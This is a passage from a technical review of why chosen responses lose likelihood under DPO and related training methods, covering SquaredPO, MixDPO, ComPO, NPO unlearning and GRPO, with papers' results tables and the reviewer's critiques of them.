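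A second condition, that f has its minimum at 1 or above, is needed to avoid a guaranteed drop in the chosen response's probability. The paper shows that the same loss also follows from a weaker objective, which penalises changes only for responses in the dataset. Suppose some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those in it. If f has its only minimum at c, where c is at most 1, then any policy that is optimal for the weaker objective multiplies the probability of every response in the dataset by c or less. For the KL divergence, c is 1/e, so the chosen response's probability falls by at least 63%.

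The condition is necessary, but the paper doesn't prove that it is sufficient. It also concerns optimal policies, not the path that training takes. A 63% fall in probability is a fall of only one unit in log-probability. The falls in real training runs are often many times larger, so this result can't be the main explanation for them.

The paper's own loss, SquaredPO, uses f(t) = ½(ln t)², which meets both conditions and isn't convex. Its slope is (ln t)/t, so SquaredPO resembles DPO with beta divided by t. If the chosen response becomes less likely, its effective beta grows and the loss pushes its probability back up more strongly. This push is proportional to (1 − s)e⁻ˢ, where s = ln t⁺ is the change in the response's log-probability. At s = −1, the push is 5.4 times its initial value. Above s = 1, the push turns negative, so SquaredPO stops the chosen response from becoming much more than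 e times as likely as before.

The researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on TL;DR for four epochs, with beta at 0.01. The chosen summaries still became less likely under SquaredPO, but by much less than under DPO. Of the chosen summaries that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.6% continued to become less likely in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. The table gives the win rate against the original model, with GPT-4 as the judge. χPO, another loss in this family, adds a second penalty alongside the KL divergence.

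| Epochs | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 51.8 |
| 2 | 50.6 | 48.9 | 45.0 |
| 4 | 51.0 | 48.3 | 34.7 |

SquaredPO prevented the damage that DPO did with longer training, but it hardly improved on the original model either. This may be because it keeps the whole model much closer to where it started. Under its formula, if the rejected response loses 5 units of log-probability, the pair's margin is already about 7.4 and the update almost vanishes. DPO at the same beta, 0.01, would need a relative gain of about 740 units to reach that margin. Comparing SquaredPO with DPO at a larger beta would test this explanation, since 0.01 is a tenth of the usual value. The two methods' first-epoch models scored almost the same on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, with DPO very slightly ahead.

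### What if the chosen response is mediocre?

The main objection to all these remedies is that they keep the dataset's chosen responses likely even when the model can already write better ones. This may be true of newer models, because many public datasets contain answers from older models.

Several results support the objection in open-ended chat. DPO-Shift did worst where it kept the chosen responses most likely, and NCA was slightly behind DPO. In their work on small-margin preferences, Pang, Zhu and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B models that other researchers had trained on UltraFeedback with various losses. CPO and ORPO, which both include an SFT term, had length-adjusted win rates of 4.25% and 5.43% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 9.37% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, they scored 12.8% and 14.4%, compared with 20.4% for DPO. But unlike DPO, neither loss uses a reference model, so the SFT term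 may not be the cause of the lower scores.

Results from the paper's own method, MixDPO, show more directly that the amount of SFT matters. MixDPO runs DPO on most pairs, then SFT on the chosen responses of pairs whose two responses have similar ratings. When SFT covered roughly a tenth of the pairs, the length-adjusted win rate was 14.42%. When it covered about half, the win rate was 3.80%, about the same as before preference training. Even the best version scored 16.6% on Arena-Hard, lower than DPO.

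Chen and colleagues reply that the right loss depends on the task. In maths and coding, good responses are rare and the chosen one is often correct, so keeping the model close to it helps. In summarisation or role-play, a preference only shows that one response is better than another, and they think DPO may be the better choice. The two APO losses are based on a similar distinction between datasets.

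The objection is also weaker against a one-sided penalty like DPO-Positive's, which doesn't require the chosen response to become more likely than it was. The chosen response is so unlikely to begin with that keeping its probability the same still lets better responses become much more likely. The penalty can limit the model's improvement only through the weights that the chosen response shares with other text.

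Another answer is to replace the chosen responses as the model improves. Pang, Yuan and colleagues had each new model write the solutions for the next round of training. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 73.1% after the first round to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% after the next three. Training on twice as many pairs from the original model reached only 74.8%, so most of the improvement came from updating the model and its solutions. This works well for maths, where a program can check the final answer. For open-ended chat, somebody has to judge whether the new chosen responses are better than the old ones.

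## Can changing the training data or its order prevent the fall?

Developers can also keep the DPO loss as it is and change the earlier SFT stage, the source of the response pairs, or how they use each pair. Training only on pairs with low CHES scores made the chosen responses more likely in short runs, and SFT on both the chosen and rejected responses has slowed the fall in a small model. Most of the other evidence is win rates, which can improve even if the chosen responses become less likely.

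### SFT on both responses

According to the squeezing argument, DPO does the most damage when it pushes down a response that is already unlikely. Ren and Sutherland therefore tried running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses, so that the rejected ones would be likely when DPO began. Many of the rejected responses are reasonable answers too, so training on them is less counterproductive than it sounds.

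They trained two copies of Qwen1.5 1.8B on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH. Each copy had two epochs of SFT, the first on only the chosen responses and the second on both the chosen and rejected responses. Both copies then went through identical DPO. The table shows the win rate of the second copy against the first.

| Epochs of DPO | ChatGPT as judge | Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
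| 2 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

The extra SFT made the model slightly worse before DPO. After DPO, it was better than the model without the extra SFT, although the judges disagree about how much better. Both models may have deteriorated during the longer runs, so a win rate between them doesn't show that the method beats ordinary DPO stopped at the right time.

The benefit depends on the DPO stage that follows. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran SFT on both the chosen and rejected responses from UltraFeedback, without DPO afterwards. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B both scored slightly lower on AlpacaEval 2 than they did after SFT on the chosen responses alone.

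In Ren and Sutherland's experiment, the chosen responses gained about as much likelihood during SFT whether or not it included the rejected responses. During DPO the chosen responses still became less likely, but more slowly if SFT had included the rejected ones. In that case, the log-probability of the model's top tokens dropped when DPO began, then rose more slowly than it did when SFT had left the rejected responses out. This fits the squeezing argument, because the rejected responses were now among the model's most likely outputs and DPO was taking probability from those outputs.

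Another possible explanation comes from the gradient condition. A token's gradient tends to shrink as the token becomes more likely, so SFT on the rejected responses should shrink their gradients and weaken their effect on the chosen responses. The extra SFT examples are a less likely cause, since longer SFT on the chosen responses had made the fall faster.

If SFT makes a rejected response more likely than the chosen one, it could stay that way after DPO, which often fails to correct a wrong ranking in the reference model. Ren and Sutherland see no need to worry about fitting the rejected responses too closely, because DPO pushes harder on pairs that the model can't separate. But DPO measures separation relative to the reference model. If the reference model is the model after SFT, every pair starts with the same weight, however likely SFT has made the rejected response.

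### When DPO should raise a response

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (June 2025) derives a rule for which responses a DPO step makes more likely. The rule compares two winning probabilities for a response y, both averaged over the competitors y′ it is paired with in the data. The true winning probability is the chance that people prefer y to y′. The implied winning probability is the model's value for that chance, σ(r̂(x, y) − r̂(x, y′)), where r̂ is the implicit reward. According to the theorem, a small step makes y more likely if its true winning probability is above the implied one, and less likely if it is below.

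Suppose response B is compared with A and C equally often. People prefer B to A 30% of the time and B to C 80% of the time, so B's true probability of winning is 0.55. At the start of training, all implicit rewards are zero and the model implies 0.5, so B becomes more likely. If the model later implies that B beats A 30% of the time and C 90% of the time, the average is 0.6, which overestimates B, so the next DPO step corrects this by making B less likely.

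With a finite dataset, the share of recorded comparisons that a response won replaces its true winning probability. If B wins one comparison and loses two, its share is one third, so the first DPO step makes it less likely even though it is the chosen response in one pair.

But this version can't explain most observed displacement. Many preference datasets have only one pair per prompt. A response that wins its only pair has a share of 1, which is always above the implied probability, so the theorem predicts that its likelihood will rise at every step.

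The theorem leaves out the influence of one response on another, including the effect of probabilities having to sum to one. It therefore misses the semantic spillover between pairs. In the paper's experiment, a training step on a single pair made the chosen response more likely, but a step on a whole batch made many chosen responses less likely.

### What on-policy sampling can fix

On-policy sampling builds the comparisons from responses the model is likely to write. A public dataset may contain few such responses, and the DPO loss then provides no information about them. If developers sample new pairs after each round of training, a bad response that has gained a lot of probability will probably appear in the next round, where a judge can mark it as rejected. Sampling only once, from the starting model, doesn't provide this correction.

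On-policy rejected responses also start out more likely, which should weaken the squeeze. But sampling from the model doesn't make the chosen and rejected responses less alike, and may make them more alike. That could be why the chosen responses still became less likely in the AlpacaFarm, Baichuan and refusal experiments.

Some of those falls may even be desirable. Suppose the model writes two responses to each prompt and a judge always picks the better one. In a quarter of the pairs, both responses come from the worse half of the model's output. The chosen one would lose most comparisons with other samples, so by the winning-probability rule it should become less likely at first. On-policy sampling can't prevent this fall.

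The sampling paper also tested improving the chosen responses. It started with Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 8B after SFT, sampled several responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and used the one that a reward model scored highest as the chosen response. The model trained with DPO on these data won 52.7% of comparisons against the model trained with DPO on the original data. A second round, with new samples from the improved model, produced a model that won 52.1% against the first-round model and 58.6" against the model trained on the original data. The second-round model also had more training, and the paper reports rewards and win rates but not the likelihood of the chosen responses.

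The paper also proves that repeated rounds of DPO converge on the right answer in a simplified model whose responses are numbers drawn from a normal distribution. With beta and the initial variance both equal to 1, one round leaves a third of the initial error and four rounds leave a ninth. But this model has no similarities in meaning between responses, so the proof doesn't account for the paper's proposed cause of displacement.

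### The case for and against discarding similar pairs

If similar pairs cause most of the fall, dropping them should reduce it. Filtering by CHES score worked well on the refusal data, where most pairs gave no information about whether to refuse. But in other datasets, similar pairs can be the most informative ones. For example, two maths solutions that differ in a single number show exactly where the mistake is, and dropping the pair would lose that information.

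Pang and colleagues tried CHES filtering in general chat. They trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Length-adjusted win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 3.73 | 10.19 |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.37 | 16.77 |
| DPO on 90% of pairs, selected by CHES | 8.13 | 13.91 |
| DPO on 50% of pairs, selected by CHES | 6.16 | 11.93 |
| MixDPO, pairs divided by rating gap | 14.42 | 36.65 |
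| MixDPO, pairs divided by embedding distance | 8.75 | 19.13 |

Filtering didn't help, and stricter filtering did worse. The standard error of DPO's raw win rate is about 1.3 points, so the result for 90% could partly be noise, but the drop at 50% is harder to explain that way. However, half as many pairs also means half as many updates per epoch, so a random half of the data would have been a useful comparison. These results suggest that avoiding high-scoring pairs doesn't necessarily produce better chat responses, though they don't contradict the finding that such pairs make chosen responses less likely.

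### Using SFT for the difficult pairs

MixDPO runs DPO on most pairs and SFT on pairs whose two responses have similar ratings. Pang and colleagues run DPO first, moving from the largest rating gaps to smaller ones, and then SFT. In UltraFeedback, SFT covered 7,387 of about 61,000 pairs. SFT never pushes down the rejected responses in these pairs, so they can't contribute to the fall through a negative gradient. The final SFT stage may also restore some of the likelihood that other chosen responses lost during DPO.

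Sorting the pairs and switching to SFT each improved the results. MixDPO raised the length-adjusted win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 19.53% under DPO to 29.47%, and that of Mistral 7B from 5.14% to 7.67%. But the comparison is somewhat biased towards MixDPO, because Pang and colleagues tuned its learning rate but took the DPO models from another group.

They don't report the likelihood of the chosen responses here either. In their own data, pairs with smaller rating gaps tended to have embeddings that were further apart, which suggests that a small gap is a poor sign of similarity. In one pair with equal ratings, both responses suggest the word "infuse" and differ only in a preposition. In another, one response to "How have you been?" says it is doing well, while the other explains that an AI has no feelings.

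When the researchers divided the pairs by embedding distance instead, the length-adjusted win rate was slightly lower than DPO's. That run used a learning rate ten times lower, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, MixDPO's gains may come from learning clear preferences first rather than from protecting the chosen responses in similar pairs. The method also needs reliable ratings. When the researchers swapped the most difficult tenth of the pairs with the next tenth, the length-adjusted win rate fell to 8.72%.

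Order alone is unlikely to explain the gains either, since Wang and colleagues' controlled DPO also improved on DPO with nearly the opposite schedule.

### Using pairs only as comparisons

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) proposes comparison-based preference optimization (ComPO), which uses small-margin pairs without computing the gradient of a preference loss. Here a small margin means that the reference model's log-probabilities for the two responses differ by at most 3. ComPO works as follows:

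1. Train the model with DPO on all the other pairs.
2. Take a small-margin pair and make a tiny random change to the weights of the model's output layer. Check whether the chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely.
3. Repeat this about 1,600 to 1,800 times from the same starting weights.
4. Add up the directions of the changes that passed, subtract those that failed, and keep only the largest entries of the result.
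5. Move the weights a short way in that direction, further if more changes passed. If 20% or fewer passed, skip the pair.

Each test depends on whether the chosen response becomes less likely, which the DPO loss does not measure. Suppose one change moves the chosen and rejected log-probabilities by +0.1 and −0.3, and another moves them by −0.2 and −1.0. The second lowers the DPO loss more because it widens the gap by 0.8 instead of 0.4, but only the first passes the tests.

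The researchers ran 100 steps of ComPO on small-margin pairs from UltraFeedback. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | DPO on all pairs | DPO without small-margin pairs | The same, then ComPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Base | 9.71 | 9.41 | 11.66 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 24.14 | 23.89 | 26.17 |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 4.14 | 4.28 | 5.39 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 32.59 | 32.92 | 35.79 |

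Dropping the small-margin pairs barely changed the results, and ComPO then added between one and three points. For Mistral 7B Instruct, 26.17 is the best of five runs, and the mean was 25.02, less than a point above DPO. The same model's score on Arena-Hard fell from 14.4 to 10.5, which the researchers think may be because its answers were shorter.

ComPO gave a similar gain when the DPO stage had used all the pairs, so excluding small-margin pairs from DPO doesn't seem to matter much. Running ComPO on randomly chosen pairs would help show whether the small margins matter at all, since two responses can have nearly equal log-probabilities and still be completely different.

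In the reported trials on example pairs, ComPO never made the chosen response less likely, but the changes were tiny. In one trial with Llama 3 8B Instruct, the chosen response's log-probability rose from −46.761 to −46.728 and the rejected one's fell from −47.410 to −47.520. ComPO may avoid adding to the fall on such pairs, but gains of this size couldn't reverse a fall of tens of units during the DPO stage.

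A newer version samples responses from the current model and takes smaller steps once the model has drifted too far from the reference. It also revisits pairs that passed the 20% threshold. With Gemma 3 4B, these additions raised the length-adjusted win rate from 40.00% to 42.55%. DPO alone reached 38.30%.

### What the methods cost

SFT on both responses doubles the number of SFT examples but needs no new data. MixDPO adds almost no overhead if the dataset already has ratings. CHES filtering can take longer than training. Pang and colleagues took about 50 minutes on eight H100 GPUs to score 60,000 pairs, compared with 40 minutes to train on the full dataset.

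ComPO needs far more computation than DPO but less memory. With Mistral 7B, 600 random changes took 50 seconds on 30 A40 GPUs. At that rate, 100 steps with 1,600 changes each would take about 3.7 hours, or more than 100 GPU-hours. For Llama 3 8B, ComPO used about 23 GB of memory per GPU, compared with 77 GB for DPO on different hardware. It could suit a developer who has many small GPUs and an existing DPO model to refine.

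## Does the same thing happen in unlearning and reinforcement learning?

Something similar happens in both, although neither needs preference pairs. As Ren points out in his thesis, an easy way to make a model forget or avoid an output is to reverse the sign of an ordinary training step. This lowers the output's probability without specifying what should replace it. Unlearning applies such steps to text the model should no longer know, and reinforcement learning applies them to answers that score badly.

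### Gradient ascent on unwanted text

Unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular training data, such as private details or copyrighted books. Ideally, the result would match a model trained from scratch without those data, but retraining a language model usually costs too much. Gradient ascent, a common shortcut, reverses SFT by minimising the average log-probability of the unwanted text, called the forget set.

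*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested this on TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors. The researchers first trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 20 questions and answers about each author, then tried to make it forget some of the authors without harming the rest of its knowledge.

Gradient ascent soon destroyed the model's general ability and left it writing gibberish, which Zhang and colleagues call catastrophic collapse. They measured forgetting by comparing the model with a retrained one that doesn't know the forgotten authors but still writes normally. By this measure, forgetting improved briefly, then worsened as the model's writing broke down. When the model had to forget only two authors, forgetting was best at the sixth training step and then got much worse. The best stopping point varied between tasks with no clear pattern.

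The collapse follows from the loss, which has no minimum because a log-probability can fall forever. The gradient doesn't shrink as the text becomes unlikely, so training keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped producing that text. There is also no chosen response to push probability up and offset the squeezing effect. Without chosen responses, this isn't strictly likelihood displacement, but good text loses probability for related reasons.

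### DPO without the chosen response

Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) treats each text in the forget set as a rejected response with no chosen one. Removing the chosen response's implicit reward from the DPO loss and rescaling the result gives

$$\ell = -\frac{2}{\beta}\ln\sigma\big(-\hat r(x,y)\big) = \frac{2}{\beta}\ln\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

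Its gradient is the gradient ascent one multiplied by

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta}+\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta}}$$

At the start, W is 1, so NPO and gradient ascent take the same step. With beta at 0.1, W drops to 0.54 once the text's log-probability has fallen by 10, to 0.24 after a fall of 20, and to 0.04 after a fall of 40. Gradient ascent keeps a weight of 1 throughout. As beta approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent.

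DPO has no such brake, because its weight depends only on the margin, which doesn't change when both responses fall together.

NPO slows the fall in likelihood but never stops it. Zhang and colleagues prove this for a simple classifier whose training examples barely interact. Under gradient ascent, the weights move a distance proportional to the number of steps, but under NPO the distance is proportional only to the logarithm of that number.

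On TOFU, they compared each unlearned model with a retrained one using a statistical test, and counted a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. This is a lenient standard, since a high p-value only means the test found no clear difference. When the task was to forget 5% of the authors, only versions of NPO met this standard. At 10%, only NPO with a retain loss, which is ordinary SFT on the data the model should keep, met it while preserving most of the model's general ability. After the researchers tuned the weight of the retain loss, this combination also succeeded at forgetting 50% and 90% of the authors.

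The retain loss unexpectedly improved forgetting too. On the 10% task, forgetting improved as the weight of the retain loss rose from 0 to 2, then worsened as the weight rose to 5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts in it.

### What unlearned models write instead

Since NPO penalises unwanted outputs without any positive feedback, as *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) notes, the loss doesn't determine what replaces them. Zhang and colleagues' sample answers differ considerably by method:

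- Models trained with gradient ascent tended to repeat words or write gibberish.
- Models trained with DPO, or to answer "I don't know" to questions about the forgotten authors, often claimed not to know common facts as well.
- With NPO and a retain loss, the model gave fluent but wrong answers about the forgotten authors, in much the same form as before, and answered other questions correctly.

The fluent wrong answers count as a success on the benchmark, because a retrained model would also have to guess. They may be a poor result for a developer removing facts about a real person, since the model could invent new ones. "I don't know" would be safer there, but a model trained to say it also says it in response to questions that don't call for it, similar to what Lu and colleagues saw with refusals.

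### Group relative policy optimization

Much recent reinforcement learning for reasoning uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. For each question, the model writes a group of answers and a program gives each one a reward, typically 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The advantage of answer i measures how far its reward rᵢ is from the group's average:

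$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training raises the log-probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for answers with a negative advantage. Every token in an answer has the same advantage, whether or not it contributed to the result.

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If six are correct, these become 0.58 and −1.73, so training penalizes each remaining wrong answer more heavily as the model improves. The advantages always sum to zero, much as DPO gives the chosen and rejected responses equal and opposite weights. If all eight answers are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on training.

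### Correct answers that gain little

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, found that GRPO sometimes raises the likelihood of correct answers very little or even lowers it. They call this lazy likelihood displacement (LLD). Unlike likelihood displacement as Razin and colleagues define it, LLD includes cases where a correct answer becomes slightly more likely.

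The researchers tested three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems. Each model wrote eight answers per question, and the researchers kept only questions that received both correct and wrong answers. For each question, they took one GRPO step from the original weights and measured the average change in the correct answers' log-probabilities.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the correct answers became less likely on a significant share of the questions. With the two Qwen models, their likelihood changed only slightly on many questions. When the researchers removed the negative gradients, the likelihood of the correct answers rose much more, often several times as much on the questions where GRPO had helped least.

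Negative gradients were still useful overall. Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B averaged 39.84% on five maths tests after a full training run without them, compared with 41.14% under ordinary GRPO. On some questions, the likelihood of correct answers also rose less without them.

Ren's analysis of GRPO explains how both can happen. The effect of a training token on a token in a correct answer has the same sign as

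$$A\,\langle g_{\text{correct}},\, g_{\text{train}}\rangle$$

where A is the advantage of the answer that contains the training token, and the two g's are the gradients of the tokens' log-probabilities. A token in a wrong answer does harm if its gradient points the same way as the correct token's, but helps if it points the opposite way. A token in another correct answer can also do harm, if its gradient points the opposite way.

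The harm was greatest where wrong answers were nearly right. In one example, the model had to count the odd primes below 30. The wrong answer listed the primes correctly but left out 29 at a later step, so it gave 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalised the correct steps along with the mistake.

Deng and colleagues extended the theorem behind the CHES score from pairs of responses to groups to predict which questions would show LLD. The new score compares the hidden embeddings of correct answers with those of wrong ones. The ten questions it ranked highest included five of the ten with the smallest gains for the DeepSeek model and six of the ten for Qwen2.5-Math. A random ranking would find about two. They didn't compare the score with simpler predictors, such as answer length or the share of correct answers.

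*ANCORA* (2026) instead attributes LLD to the small number of samples. With eight answers, the penalty falls on a few mistakes rather than being spread over all possible ones, and correct answers that share structure with those mistakes also lose probability. The two explanations are compatible, since both depend on shared structure. But if sampling is the main cause, LLD should weaken as more answers are sampled. Deng and colleagues used eight answers throughout, so their results can't show whether it does.

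### Penalising fewer tokens

Deng and colleagues' remedy, negative token hidden reward (NTHR), scores each token in a wrong answer by how much penalising it is expected to lower the likelihood of the correct answers. It weakens or removes the penalty on tokens that score above a threshold. The threshold depends on how strongly the correct answers support one another. In the prime-number example, high-scoring tokens included "odd", "prime" and "intersection".

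In the one-step test, removing the penalty on these tokens consistently improved the change in the correct answers' likelihood. Removing it from the same number of random tokens helped only modestly, so the choice of tokens matters. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on the five maths tests after full training.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct | 9.46 | 11.72 | 12.66 |
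| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | 23.06 | 26.96 | 28.48 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 31.36 | 33.88 | 36.30 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 19.10 | 41.14 | 41.94 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, harder training problems | 19.10 | 37.80 | 39.60 |

NTHR improved every average score, but the gains are less certain than they look. Each average weights five tests equally, although two of them, the AMC and AIME competition problems, are very small. The 3B model's gain comes almost entirely from five more correct answers on AMC and one more on AIME. With NTHR, it scored slightly lower on MATH500 and OlympiadBench than it did with ordinary GRPO.

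### Collapse in models that search

A single training step can't show whether LLD builds up over a run. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) tracked LLD through whole runs in which Qwen2.5 models learned to answer questions with a search engine. GRPO training often collapses in this setting.

The likelihood of correct responses stayed about the same at first, then declined slowly between steps 60 and 120 while the reward kept rising. After about step 120, the likelihood fell sharply, the gradients grew very large and training collapsed. The researchers also repeated the one-step test at different points in training, and between steps 120 and 140, one step made the correct responses less likely on more than half of the questions tested.

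The researchers trace this partly to search queries. When a response begins with a good query but ends with a wrong answer, GRPO penalises the query too. By step 140, about 60% of wrong responses began with a query that retrieved the same documents as a correct response. Text from the search engine also differs from what the model would write, which makes the model less confident in what it writes next. They say this low confidence strengthens the negative gradients, which lowers confidence further.

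The predictions became less concentrated before the collapse, whereas DPO usually makes them more concentrated, so squeezing alone doesn't describe this failure well. The failure looks more like the decline under a hinge loss in Shi and colleagues' experiments, where the most likely tokens lost probability as a group.

When part of a response becomes less likely, the proposed remedy penalizes only the tokens responsible. It resembles DPO-Positive, which also takes effect only after likelihood falls. The remedy stabilized training and, compared with ordinary GRPO, improved results on seven question-answering benchmarks by 45.2% for the 3B model and 37.1% for the 7B model.

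These gains support the claim that LLD contributes to the collapse, but the penalty also keeps the model closer to its earlier versions, which could stabilise training for other reasons. Another reason for caution is that the reward rose for about 60 steps in the middle of the run while correct responses became less likely, so the early decline did no visible harm.

### Concentration on the most likely token

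Reinforcement learning often makes a model more likely to answer correctly on its first attempt, but not much more likely to succeed when given many attempts. In *Beyond the Sampled Token* (October 2025), Peng, Ren and colleagues attribute this to probability concentrating on the top token at each position, which makes the attempts so similar that extra ones add little.

They argue that both kinds of update contribute. When training penalises a token other than the most likely one, the most likely token gains the most probability, as in the squeezing effect. When training rewards an answer, it usually raises tokens that were already the most likely, because the model samples those most often.

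The argument about rewards leaves out an opposing effect. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.8. The model samples it 80% of the time, and a small reward ε raises its logit by 0.2ε. The other 20% of the time, the reward goes to another token and lowers the top token's logit by 0.8ε. On average, the two effects cancel. The top token therefore gains only if it leads to correct answers more often than the alternatives, or if chance differences between small samples build up.

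Peng and colleagues observed the concentration during training. It was strongest with positive updates alone and weakest, though still present, with negative updates alone. The table shows the share of problems that Qwen2.5-Math 7B solved in a single attempt and the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts, both averaged over six maths benchmarks.

| Training | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
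| None | 25.8 | 76.4 |
| GRPO | 41.7 | 76.1 |
| Positive updates only | 39.5 | 72.5 |
| Negative updates only | 39.5 | 80.3 |
| CaSP | 43.4 | 80.5 |

The proposed method, CaSP, gives part of each reward to other likely tokens and strengthens the penalty only when a wrong answer used the most likely token. It does this only at positions where the model is relatively uncertain.

An experiment in Ren's thesis seems to contradict the results for positive updates, but it used random sequences instead of the model's own samples. Ren trained a small model with a vocabulary of 16 tokens, in which each token depends only on the one before it. Positive updates on random sequences flattened the model's predictions, and adding equally strong negative updates on other random sequences made the predictions more peaked. Rewarding tokens drawn evenly from the vocabulary spreads probability out, while rewarding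 the model's own samples tends to reinforce its existing preferences.

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the similarity between hidden embeddings. Their average cosine similarity was 0.61 in Pythia 2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5 3B, even for unrelated text. The paper splits the influence of one position on another into two parts, one that depends directly on the embeddings and one that depends on how training changes them. If no two embeddings have a negative inner product, the first part of a rewarded update raises the sampled token more than any other token, whatever the context.

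This can explain how an update makes the same token more likely in unrelated contexts. It explains growing confidence under GRPO less well, because a negative advantage reverses the effect and the advantages in each group sum to zero. The second part of the influence could also strengthen or offset the effect.

### Fresh samples and explicit targets

The methods differ most in where their examples come from and in what makes the downward push weaken.

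| Method | Pushed down | Pulled up | When the downward push weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Forget set | Nothing | Never |
| NPO | Forget set | Nothing | As the text becomes less likely |
| DPO | Rejected responses | Chosen responses | As the margin grows |
| GRPO | New answers that score below average | New answers that score above average | As the model stops writing such answers |

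GRPO mostly avoids pushing down answers that are already unlikely, because it trains on fresh samples from the model. If a wrong answer's probability falls from 0.1 to 0.001, its expected number of appearances in a group of eight falls from 0.8 to 0.008, so training rarely pushes it down further. Gradient ascent would keep pushing it down at full strength. Fresh samples also reveal when other bad answers have taken its place, as they do in repeated rounds of on-policy DPO.

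Similar responses cause harm in GRPO as they do in DPO, and the harm may get worse as the model improves and its wrong answers contain more correct steps. Squeezing can also occur in GRPO, since a long answer usually contains some tokens to which the model assigned low probability.

When training makes a response less likely without specifying what should replace it, the result depends on what else the model is likely to write. Qwen2.5-Math 7B already solved a quarter of the maths problems on its first attempt, so pushing down its wrong answers left good ones to take their place. But on the logic puzzles Peng and colleagues used, Qwen2.5 7B initially solved only 3.1% on its first attempt. A method that relies heavily on negative updates lowered this to 0.8%, while GRPO raised it to 34.0%.
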